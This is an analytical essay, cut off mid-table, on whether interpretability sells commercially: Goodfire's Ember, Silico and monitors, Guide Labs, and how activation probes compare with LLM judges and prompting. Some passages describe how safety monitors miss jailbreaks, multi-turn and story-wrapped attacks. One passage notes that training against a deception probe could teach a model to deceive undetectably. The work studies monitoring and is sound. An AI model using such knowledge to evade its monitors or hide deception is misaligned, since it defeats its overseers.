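In April 2025, Goodfire raised $50 million from Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* still called Ember the company's flagship, but promised projects with frontier developers. That month, Goodfire also described the Llama service as an early application of a broader platform, in a note added to Ember's launch page.

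Ember was publicly available for about 14 months. In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and withdrew Ember's SAE demo and API. It now offered a "model design environment", a platform its staff would use alongside customers to study, improve and monitor models. Goodfire said it would "engage deeply and selectively" with teams building frontier systems or systems for high-stakes work.

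Silico, an AI agent that does research on other AI models, followed in April 2026. A user might ask it why a model keeps making a certain mistake, and Silico plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites companies that train or fine-tune models to request access. In May, Goodfire announced that it had passed SOC 2 Type II, an independent security audit that large companies often require of their suppliers. The post, *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, also invites readers to ask about Silico.

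In the summer, Goodfire began selling individual subscriptions to Silico for $1,000 a month. In October, it began selling monitors through Baseten, an inference host.

### Why Goodfire may have withdrawn Ember

In 2024, Goodfire's typical customer was supposed to be an engineer building a product on a finished model. By 2026, it was more often a team training its own model. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main reasons customers come to the company: to design models, which includes monitoring them in use, and to make scientific discoveries. It doesn't mention one of Ho's early examples, adjusting one assistant's style for ten groups of customers.

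This fits the view that developers and hosts are the main customers for interpretability. Even the Baseten monitors, which may protect ordinary businesses, reach them through a host. The customers also tended to move quickly to newer models, as Ho had noticed in 2024, which was another problem for a company selling features of one particular model.

But Goodfire gave no reason when it withdrew the service, and weak demand is only one possible explanation. Its researchers may have lost faith in the technique. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Balsam and McGrath, describes a shift in their research from SAEs to the geometry of a model's activations.

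Balsam has since explained why this matters for steering. Models seem to represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If an engineer pushes the activations in a straight line from Monday toward Friday, the activations pass through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Balsam thinks this is why Ember's users had to find a "sweet spot" between weak steering, which did nothing, and strong steering, which produced gibberish. If so, Goodfire might have dropped Ember even if people were willing to pay for it. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists SAEs among the tools that Silico uses, so Goodfire didn't give up on them altogether.

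Ember's models were also getting old, and Goodfire would have had to train new SAEs each time its customers switched to newer models. It had the technical ability to work on larger models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, published in the month of the withdrawal, describes extending its core techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single overnight run. But keeping such a model continuously available to the public is much more expensive than a single overnight study.

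Finally, Goodfire may have had better uses for its engineers. Suppose Ember earned $500,000 a year and needed four engineers, who could instead complete two $1 million contracts. Goodfire would be right to withdraw Ember even if every customer was happy with it.

Tilde, a competitor, made a similar change. According to Contrary, it released Sieve, a set of tools for using SAEs to control models, a week before Ember came out. By 2025, Tilde had shifted its focus to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train. Both companies may have changed direction because they found too few buyers, or because they ran into the same technical problem with SAEs, which both products relied on.

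The withdrawal is fairly good evidence that Goodfire wasn't making much money from selling steering by the token, because companies rarely abandon lucrative products. It is much weaker evidence that businesses don't want to steer models, since they might have bought a version that worked better on a model they already used.

### What $1,000 a month buys

Balsam said of Silico on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price". A subscription includes credits for about five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Silico runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Balsam said long experiments use a lot of tokens. Customers can also spend credits on computing time, or connect their own computers without being charged for computing.

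Given these costs, Balsam's remark doesn't necessarily mean that Goodfire has few subscribers. A thousand subscribers would bring in $12 million a year, but Goodfire would make little profit if it spent most of that on tokens and computers. The price may also be part of a plan to attract researchers early. Goodfire offered new subscribers half price for two months, set up grants for researchers in life sciences and AI safety, and hopes to lower the price later.

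The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said that Goodfire had earned money from its expertise through "7 figure deals with huge companies", and asked whether Silico might undercut them. The podcast's automatic transcript wrongly attributes the start of this question to Balsam, but the figure came from Labenz. Balsam neither confirmed nor disputed it. He replied that Goodfire would keep sending its researchers to work with enterprise customers, because skilled people get more out of research agents than unskilled people. A $1 million contract, the smallest that would fit Labenz's description, would bring in as much as 83 people paying the full subscription price for a year.

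Even strong sales of Silico wouldn't clearly show demand for models that can be inspected, because some customers use it for work that has little to do with understanding a model. Balsam calls it "pretty general purpose". Baseten has used it to study how to compress the KV cache, the stored computations that save a model from reprocessing earlier text. This would make models cheaper to run but not easier to understand. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI, uses Silico to automate the later stages of training. A company might pay for the same help from an agent that didn't examine a model's activations.

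Other projects depend directly on a model's internals. In one, a user's model had started opening its answers with the same token during a reinforcement learning run. The user found the cause, edited the weights and restored the variety of the answers without repeating the run. Such savings could make interpretability valuable to developers, although the user's identity and the amount saved are not public.

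### Sorting the customers by what they bought

Goodfire calls some of the organisations it works with customers and others partners or collaborators. A partner may pay, share the costs or just provide an interesting model to study. The table lists what is publicly known about the main organisations.

| Organisation | What it got or used | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | A guardrail for personal data | Goodfire presents it as a customer; price not public |
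| Prima Mente | A scientific finding from its medical model | The press called it a customer; price not public |
| Arc Institute | Readable features from its DNA model | Described as a collaborator; terms not public |
| Mayo Clinic | Research on medical AI | Described as a partner; terms not public |
| Ai2 | Research into the effects of its training data | No known purchase |
| Prime Intellect | Silico, for work on training | Named as a user; terms not public |
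| Baseten | Silico, for research on efficiency | Named as a user; terms not public |

Rakuten is the clearest example of a large business using a product based on a model's internals. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* describes a guardrail that filters out names, addresses, phone numbers and emails before they reach outside model providers. The guardrail had to miss as little personal data as possible and run cheaply at scale. Goodfire couldn't train it on customers' data, so it had to use only invented examples.

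None of these requirements involved understanding a model. The two companies tested several methods and chose probes on SAE features because the probes performed best. Rakuten would presumably have bought an ordinary filter if one had performed better. The sale is good evidence that interpretability can produce something a business will use, but it also fits the view that businesses want results and don't mind which method produces them.

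The scientific customers instead want to find out what a model has learned. Prima Mente built a model to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in cfDNA, fragments of DNA that circulate outside cells. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length was useful for diagnosis. The article also calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers.

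Better tests of the model's output could show Prima Mente that the diagnoses were accurate, but might never have led it to look at fragment length. The customer wants the finding itself, so a guardrail or a warranty is no substitute. The same is true of Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation whose model Evo 2 was trained on DNA from across the living world. Goodfire used an SAE to find features in Evo 2 for known biological structures, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with helping Arc to extract new biological concepts.

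Scientific discovery is probably the best existing evidence that some organisations value legibility for its own sake, but it's a different market from the banks and hospitals that Amodei and Guide Labs described. A research institute usually has the weights of the model it wants to study, and a discovery from one model may never need repeating. Goodfire made these discoveries in models that weren't built to be readable, so they don't show demand for a new architecture. Mayo Clinic is a hospital, but Goodfire says their work together involves discovering new science, improving models and checking that results are sound. It hasn't said that Mayo's doctors use its tools to check diagnoses.

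Debugging work is harder to count as sales. In the project that Ai2 described, Goodfire studied why preference training had made Ai2's Olmo model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Part of the cause was a set of training examples that marked the compliant answer as better. Goodfire also found that training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which nobody would have thought to test for. The demonstration was impressive, but Goodfire was developing its own method and isn't known to have charged Ai2 for the work.

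Prime Intellect is closer to a commercial customer because it uses Silico, though it might pay full price, get a discount or have a separate agreement. The terms are also unclear for Microsoft, which Goodfire has named as a partner without saying much about the work, and for OpenAI, where Goodfire's researchers are studying training runs. If OpenAI pays for that work, it could be one of Goodfire's most important customers, and the contract would be evidence that developers buy interpretability from outside suppliers.

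### Guide Labs

By December 2025, Guide Labs had closed a $9 million seed round led by Initialized Capital, with Y Combinator among the other investors. Goodfire has raised $207 million over three rounds, about 23 times as much.

Guide Labs opened Clarity in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Plant and Guo demonstrate it by asking the model to describe a computer scientist. The model first describes a man, but its description becomes gender-neutral when they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". They suggest that a company could then trust the chatbot more to support hiring. An employer would need much better evidence than one description before trusting it more.

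Plant and Guo also concede that customers can often get the same effect as amplifying a concept by changing the prompt. They think suppression is more valuable because prompts are less reliable at keeping a subject out of an answer. This argument for paying for steering is narrower than Guide Labs' general case for readable models.

Guide Labs is looking for partners that want readable models for their own fields, but its launch announcement named no customers and gave no prices. Its main commercial achievement so far is raising money from investors for its research. The absence of named customers isn't surprising for a preview only six months old. If the company still has no paying lender, hospital or drug company after a few years of offering finished products, that will be much stronger evidence against its view of the market.

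### Other sellers, and the explainable-AI companies before them

Several smaller companies also sell access to the internals of AI models. Contrary describes Reticular, which studies models of proteins, and Wisent, which sells guardrails that detect patterns in a model's activations and can change its behaviour. Wisent had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 by August 2025, and Tilde had raised $8 million. Such small sums can fund a good product, but they don't suggest that investors saw strong demand for one.

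Contrary also counts Weights & Biases as a competitor. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, bought the company in March 2025. Weights & Biases successfully sold software to model developers, but mostly for recording experiments rather than explaining what models compute. Its history shows that developers will pay outsiders for tools, but not whether they will pay for interpretability.

Before chatbots became popular, some companies sold tools for explaining machine-learning models. Most of these tools estimated how much each input contributed to a prediction. For example, a bank could learn that an applicant's income had raised their credit score and a missed payment had lowered it. Such estimates are more useful for a scoring model with thirty inputs than for an assistant that reads thousands of words.

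Two of the best-known companies moved toward monitoring. Fiddler began in 2018 with a focus on explainable AI and later sold software that monitors models and blocks unwanted outputs. TruEra, which grew out of academic research on explaining models' decisions, also came to sell testing and monitoring. The data company Snowflake emphasised those products when it agreed to buy TruEra in 2024.

These histories suggest that explanations sold better as part of a monitoring product than alone, but two companies are a small sample, and an acquisition can mean either success or few other options. Free software probably made explanations harder to sell. Contrary points out that InterpretML, for example, gives developers several explanation methods at no cost. Goodfire's work is harder to copy, but the company also faces some competition from free tools and developers' own research teams.

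The older companies are also a reason to be cautious about market estimates. Contrary put the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. If that category includes software for monitoring models, auditing their fairness and tracing their decisions, most of the money could go to products that don't use a model's activations. The total therefore shouldn't be treated as the potential market for Goodfire or Guide Labs.

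### Valuation, use and revenue

Contrary put Goodfire's valuation at $200 million in April 2025, and it was $1.25 billion ten months later. OpenAI then explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. These figures show that investors and OpenAI have high hopes for Goodfire, but they are weak evidence of its present sales. An investor who thought Goodfire had a 5% chance of becoming worth $25 billion, and would otherwise be worth nothing, could justify a $1.25 billion valuation even if the company had no customers yet.

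Usage figures can also be a misleading measure of demand. Rakuten has 44 million monthly users in Japan, but they didn't choose the guardrail and may not know it exists, so Rakuten counts as one customer. Ember's token count had a similar problem, since one researcher running a large automated experiment could use more tokens than hundreds of people who tried Ember once.

Revenue is a better measure of demand, but Goodfire hasn't published a total, which would also need to be broken down by product and customer. If most of it came from Silico subscriptions, customers might mainly want a research assistant. A few contracts with developers would suggest a different kind of demand than many smaller payments from banks for monitors or steering. Goodfire would also need to separate sales from grants and free credits, and to report how much it spends on tokens, computers and its researchers' time,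 since a $1 million contract that takes $2 million of work to complete loses money.

Renewals would be even more informative. Companies often try a new technology because an executive is curious or it looks good in an announcement, but they are less likely to renew if nobody uses it. A standard measure is net dollar retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what it spent a year ago. Suppose ten customers each paid Goodfire $1 million last year. If two left and the other eight increased their spending to $1.5 million each, the group would now spend $12 million, and net dollar retention would be 120%.

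TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* reports that net dollar retention at Baseten, Goodfire's partner, passed 400%, and that its annual recurring revenue had tripled since a funding round earlier in the same year. These figures come from Baseten and don't include its starting revenue, but they are still good evidence that customers who start using Baseten tend to buy much more.

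Baseten's customers, however, mostly buy the computing needed to run models. A more useful number would be the share who pay extra for Goodfire's monitors, and how many of them still pay a year later. The monitors went on sale only in October 2026, so the first full year of renewal data won't be available until late 2027.

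## Whether monitors that read a model's internals beat checks on its output

Customers will probably keep paying for Goodfire's monitors only if the monitors do some job better or more cheaply than a filter or a second language model. Engineers can measure this, unlike what buyers want, and several companies have done so. Their best measurements are of detection tasks, such as spotting personal data or a request for help with a cyberattack.

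### How engineers train and run a probe

Suppose the bank wants to catch people who try to trick its assistant into revealing someone else's account. Its engineers could build a probe in five steps:

1. They collect a few thousand messages and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. They run the messages through a model and save the activations for every token from one layer, often near the middle.
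3. They adjust the probe's weights until attacks tend to score high and harmless messages low. The model's own weights stay the same.
4. They choose a rule that turns the scores of many tokens into one score for the whole message.
5. They use a fresh set of messages to choose a threshold. When a live message scores above it, the system blocks the message or sends it to someone for review.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses a simple probe of this kind as the baseline for more sophisticated methods. In one of these, "prompted probing", the model reads a description of the monitoring task and the probe then reads the resulting activations. This takes extra computation on every message.

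A simple probe takes almost no computation. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion parameters and does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A probe that reads 4,096 activations does 4,096 multiplications, about one two-millionth as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes for detecting conversations that might lead to serious harm performed about as well as medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But a reduction this large is possible only when the probe reads a model that is already processing the message for another reason.

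The rule for combining a probe's token scores can determine whether it catches an attack. Say a 1,000-token message hides a 20-token attack, and the probe gives each of the attack's tokens a score of 4 and every other token −1. The average score is −0.9, so a system that flags averages above zero misses the attack. If the system instead uses the highest average over any ten tokens in a row, the score is 4 and it catches the attack. But a long, harmless document contains so many ten-token stretches that one may score above zero by chance.

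Google DeepMind had both problems when it built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. A probe that used only the highest scores missed none but flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts. DeepMind selected a design that takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

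DeepMind also trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts. A probe is very cheap to run, but a customer has to pay, directly or indirectly, for this kind of training and selection.

### Personal data at Rakuten

For Rakuten's guardrail, Goodfire trained several kinds of probe on the activations of the sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probes classified each token of an English or Japanese message as one of four kinds of personal data or as none. Goodfire trained them only on invented messages, then tested them on real ones, which varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data.

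Llama got an F1 score of 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the personal data and write down its answer. The best probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. F1 combines the share of a detector's finds that are correct and the share of the real items it finds. For example, a detector that marked 100 items in messages containing 100 pieces of personal data, and got 96 right, would have an F1 score of 96%.

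So Llama's activations contained much more information about personal data than its written answers did. But the comparison gave the probe an advantage, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled tokens while the judge got only a prompt. Without any special training, larger judges performed about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

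A sensible buyer would compare the probe with the cheapest adequate judge, so the factor of 10 is more relevant than the factor of 500. The tenfold saving is also less secure, because it would disappear if small judges became ten times cheaper and the cost of running Llama stayed the same.

Goodfire also compared the probes with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it fine-tuned to find personal data. DeBERTa and the probes both learned from the invented messages, so this comparison is fairer than the one with an untrained judge. Goodfire measured how many pieces of personal data each method matched exactly, marking the whole item and nothing else, and how many it matched partially, marking at least half of the item. For the address "12 Rose Lane, Leeds", marking only "Rose Lane, Leeds" would be a partial match.

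DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe, the best probe in the study, on exact matches and better on partial ones. Partial matches are arguably more important for Rakuten's purpose, because a system that detects only half an address can still hold back the message.

DeBERTa was probably also cheaper to run for this one job, since it is much smaller than Llama. The savings of 10 to 500 times are relative to LLM judges, so a buyer can't use them to choose between a probe and a small fine-tuned model. Goodfire's own answer to why anyone would use its probes instead of fine-tuning is that "for some contexts, you shouldn't!"

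Its case for probes is that a customer can easily add more of them. Once Llama is running, a second probe for medical details or abusive language costs almost nothing extra and doesn't affect the first. A company that relies on fine-tuning would have to run a second model or retrain its detector, which could make it worse at its original task. Suppose Llama costs $1,000 a month to run and each small fine-tuned model costs $100. Llama with probes is then cheaper only for a company that would otherwise need more than about ten small models. Rakuten had four closely related things to detect, and a single small model could handle all of them.

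The study also shows less about access to internals than it appears to, because the probes read a sidecar model, Llama, and not the model that answered Rakuten's users. For the buyer, Llama and its probe together are a text check that takes in a message and returns a label. Zenity Labs, part of a security company, uses the same design to detect malicious prompts. It feeds each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, applies a simple classifier to the activations, and labels the prompt malicious if the score exceeds 0.5.

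A bank could keep such a detector when it switched assistants, which is useful for customers who change models often. But if this design is good enough, the bank has no reason to reward developers who give access to their models' internals.

### Malicious sessions on Kimi K3

Goodfire's newer monitors do read the internals of the model that serves the customer. In autumn 2026, it tested monitors on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. By Goodfire's own measurements, they caught 93% of malicious sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. They cost about $185 per million exchanges (a user's message and the model's reply). Two monitors that run separately from Kimi K3 cost $5,420 and about $200,000 for the same number of exchanges.

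The monitors cost little to run, but a false-alarm rate of 5.5% is high when almost all sessions are harmless. Suppose an inference host handles a million sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. The monitors would catch 930 of those, but they would also flag 5.5% of the 999,000 harmless sessions, or 54,945. Fewer than 2% of the 55,875 flagged sessions would be malicious, so a host that closed an account after every flag would close about 59 legitimate accounts for each malicious one.

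So the host needs a second check on the flagged sessions. Goodfire gives its costs per exchange and its accuracy per session, so the table assumes one exchange per session. It also assumes that a human reviewer spends three minutes on a session and costs $40 an hour.

| How the host checks a million sessions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Goodfire's monitors alone | $185 |
| Goodfire's monitors, then the $5,420 monitor on flagged sessions | $490 |
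| Goodfire's monitors, then the $200,000 monitor on flagged sessions | $11,400 |
| Goodfire's monitors, then people on flagged sessions | $112,000 |
| The $200,000 monitor on everything | $200,000 |

If the most expensive monitor is also the most accurate, the host can run it only on the sessions that Goodfire's monitors flag and save about 94% of the cost of running it on every session. The host would lose a few detections, because the second check would not cover the 70 malicious sessions that Goodfire's monitors missed. If sessions averaged ten exchanges, each automated option would cost about ten times as much, but the percentage saved would be the same as long as flagged sessions were no longer than others.

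Most of the cost now comes from false alarms. When people do the second check, the host spends about 600 times as much reviewing flags as producing them. A monitor that costs more but raises fewer false alarms could therefore reduce the total cost. If the $5,420 monitor also caught 930 malicious sessions but flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones, it would send 5,925 sessions to the $200,000 monitor instead of 55,875. The total would be about $6,600 instead of $11,400.

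The 5.5% figure also depends on which harmless sessions Goodfire used. DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of everyday short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how a famous breach happened. A host whose customers mostly write ordinary code and marketing copy will see fewer false alarms than a test full of security questions would suggest. A host that serves many security companies might see more, and the false alarms would especially annoy those customers.

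### Probes at Google and Anthropic

DeepMind's paper has the most detailed public comparison of a probe with language models that do the same job. DeepMind used Gemini models to judge whether prompts were requests for help with a cyberattack, and compared their results with those of its probes, which read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations. The table shows how often Flash and the probe DeepMind selected made each kind of mistake.

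| Mistake | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged everyday short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that used known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
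| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. The probe handled known jailbreaks better than Flash did, possibly because a jailbreak that works on a model can also work on a judge. Flash did better when the attack built up over several messages or was hidden in a story, where it probably helps to consider what the user is trying to achieve.

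DeepMind combined these mistakes into one error rate, in which false alarms on everyday prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The probe's error rate was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. DeepMind writes at one point in the paper that its probes outperformed the language models, but in its main results Flash had the lowest error of anything tested. The margins of uncertainty are wide. The safest conclusion is that the two are about equally accurate, and that the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

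Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive and more capable judge than Flash, had a slightly higher error rate of 2.2%. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, had an error rate of 3.7% and missed more than half of the attacks in very long prompts. A buyer who wanted to save money on judges would have been better off with DeepMind's probe than with Flash Lite.

DeepMind got its best results by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. One such combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In the Kimi K3 arrangement in the table above, the second monitor reviews every flag. DeepMind's version also sends Flash some prompts that the probe narrowly classifies as harmless, so Flash can catch some attacks that the probe would have missed.

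These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. Google's customers don't choose the probes or see their scores, as one would expect if model developers are the main buyers of this technology. Google also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs by trying many variations, to search for new kinds of probe, and one of the results did about as well as the design that DeepMind's researchers selected. If software can design good probes, outside suppliers will find it harder to charge developers for designing them, though they might still be able to sell well-labelled examples of attacks.

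Anthropic described its own system at about the same time. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares it with DeepMind's. Anthropic's probes read all of a model's layers and cover both the user's message and the model's reply, while DeepMind's read one layer and cover only the message. Including the reply should help catch dangerous answers to questions that sound innocent. Anthropic's probes detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they did well against people who tried to get past them. The article describes cyberattacks as a harder subject. DeepMind's explanation is that attackers' requests look very much like those from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary coding.

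Every method that DeepMind tested, including the language models, missed some attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, and DeepMind says its techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor. This matters because the argument for access to internals seemed most plausible for rare failures provoked by an attacker. On the evidence so far, probes make it affordable to check every message, but a determined attacker can get past them much as they can get past a language-model judge.

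Probes might have a clearer advantage against a deceptive model, because its activations could reveal the deception even when its text looks harmless. But the systems at Google and Anthropic look for misuse by users rather than deception by the model. A developer that used probes against deception would also have to be careful in training, because penalising the model whenever a probe detected deception might teach it to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect.

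### Whether SAEs make better probes

An SAE probe gives people named features to examine, but training the SAE takes extra work. That work is easier to justify if the probe is also more accurate than one that reads raw activations.

Google DeepMind compared plain probes with probes that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, some of which contained jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected plain probes to do better on familiar prompts and SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

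The plain probes were the most accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and were almost perfect even on the unfamiliar ones. SAE probes with a single feature did worse. Those with five or more features did nearly as well as plain probes on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This may be because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a probe that reads its features has less information. The researchers also suggested that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a plain probe could still pick up a useful mixture of many concepts.

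The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, a step toward the pragmatic approach it announced later that year. None of the probes in its January 2026 paper on Gemini use SAE features.

Goodfire got the opposite result for Rakuten. Its SAE probes beat its plain probes in nearly every experiment, and the difference was largest when probes trained on synthetic messages were tested on real ones. Goodfire was surprised and offered several explanations. The gap between training and real use may have been wider than in earlier studies. The probes labeled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE also had only eight times as many features as activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work.

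Another possible explanation is that many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. Goodfire's own tests partly support this, since the SAE probes lost their advantage on English-only data. The SAE probes also generally performed better than plain probes when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled part of the training data. SAE probes may therefore be worth the extra work for a company that has poor training examples and works in a language its model handles badly. A frontier developer with plenty of well-labelled prompts will probably do just as well with plain probes.

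### Detection without understanding

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of DeepMind's results that a probe used only for classification should not count as interpretability. An engineer can train one, check its error rate and install it without learning anything about how the model works. This is true of the Gemini probes and, for a host, of the Kimi K3 monitors. They need access to a model's activations, but they don't make the model easier for anyone to understand.

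A host buys such a monitor for cheap detection and would presumably switch to an equally accurate text check if it cost less. DeepMind's and Goodfire's figures suggest that hosts are unlikely to switch soon where the probe reads a model that is already running, because the probe adds so little computation. For a company that has to run a second model anyway, as Rakuten did, a small fine-tuned classifier is already a serious alternative to a probe. Neither kind of buyer needs a model with a different architecture.

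Marks thought interpretability could still help when developers can't collect the examples they need. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Researchers could find the SAE features related to gender and switch them off, even without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. This is close to what Guide Labs wants loan officers to be able to do. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

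Features can also help engineers check a detector before they rely on it. DeepMind's SAE probes revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts in its training data were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, then failed on real traffic. The team removed the differences, which made the test fairer and probably improved the plain probes too, although the team thought it could have found the problem without SAEs given more time. A bank's risk team might pay for a check like this when approving a new monitor, but wouldn't need to repeat it for every message.

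## Whether feature steering beats prompting and fine-tuning

Feature steering changes a model's activations, which monitors only read. Goodfire sold steering in its first product, which it has since withdrawn, and Guide Labs offers steering by invitation. Steering is worth paying for only if it controls a model better than fine-tuning does, or better than a prompt, which takes very little effort to write.

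### How steering works

To steer a model, an engineer picks a layer and adds the same pattern to its activations on every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for a token, v is the feature's direction (scaled to length 1), and α is the steering strength. The later layers receive h′ instead of h. The direction can come from an SAE or from the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept.

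Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is high when the conversation is about mortgages, and the second is high when the tone is friendly. A customer's question gives h = (4, 1), and the bank wants a friendlier answer, so it uses v = (0, 1) with α = 2. Adding 2v to h gives (4, 3), which triples the friendliness activation and leaves the mortgage activation unchanged.

If the bank sets α to 0.2, it gets (4, 1.2), which is probably too small a change to affect the model's choice of words. If it sets α to 40, it gets (4, 41). Language models usually rescale their activations to a standard size before using them, so one very large number shrinks all the others. Rescaled to its original length, (4, 41) becomes about (0.4, 4.1). The model has lost nine-tenths of the signal that the question was about mortgages, and the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training,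 so the answer may be very friendly but make no sense.

The right steering strength also varies by layer and model, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets it as a fraction of the size of each token's activations.

The most famous example of strong steering is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic added the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to Claude's representation of every word, and the model then brought up the bridge whatever people asked. This was good evidence that the feature influenced Claude's behaviour, but a business needs to change one thing about its assistant without disrupting the rest of its work, which is much harder.

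### The proposed uses, and what a prompt can do

Goodfire's 2024 essay charted how the average length of a model's answers changed as the company adjusted a feature for conciseness. A prompt can also set length, so steering may have more of an advantage for qualities without a natural unit, such as warmth, where an instruction like "be 60% warm" is vague.

A company can give different groups of customers different styles by writing one prompt with two blanks, for length and technical detail, and having its software fill them in. Three settings for each blank would give nine styles. The sliders that Goodfire imagined for users could fill in the same blanks.

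The case for steering is stronger when the goal is to suppress a topic. A prompt that forbids a topic has to mention it, and a persistent user may get the model to ignore the prompt. Users can't override an adjustment to the model's activations in the same way, although some messages might still overcome it. A filter could also block answers about the topic, but it can only reject a bad answer, while steering might produce a good one.

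Ho called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning" because a customer could choose a ready-made feature without collecting any examples. This would save customers work if ready-made features worked well.

### Early experiments on bias and refusals

After Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic tested whether steering could make Claude 3 Sonnet less biased. The summary *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs* reports that the researchers adjusted 29 features related to social bias. Adjusting a neutrality feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse, but other adjustments had side effects. For example, turning up the feature for gender bias awareness increased age bias.

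Prompting alone might be enough to reduce bias. Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports that models give less stereotyped answers when asked to be impartial. But in *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues reduced bias more with steering than with prompts. They tuned their steering directions on a set of test questions called BBQ and improved scores on it by 12.8% on average. Scores improved by 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third, so a buyer shouldn't expect the improvement on the tuning data to carry over fully.

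Side effects are a problem for safety features too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, better at refusing harmful requests. The steered model also refused more safe requests, and its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell. It did not refuse any of the questions in those tests, so the steering seems to have damaged its abilities directly.

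### AxBench

These experiments covered only a few behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts, taken from the labels of existing SAE features, using two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The team had no obvious reason to want steering to do badly, since it included Christopher Potts, who defends interpretability research, and was also proposing its own steering method.

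For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions unrelated to it. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any grade of 0 makes the score 0, so a model like Golden Gate Claude would score badly whenever it ignored the question. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best on half of the instructions, and measured the score on the other half.

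In the prompting condition, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request. The table shows the average scores for concepts taken from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
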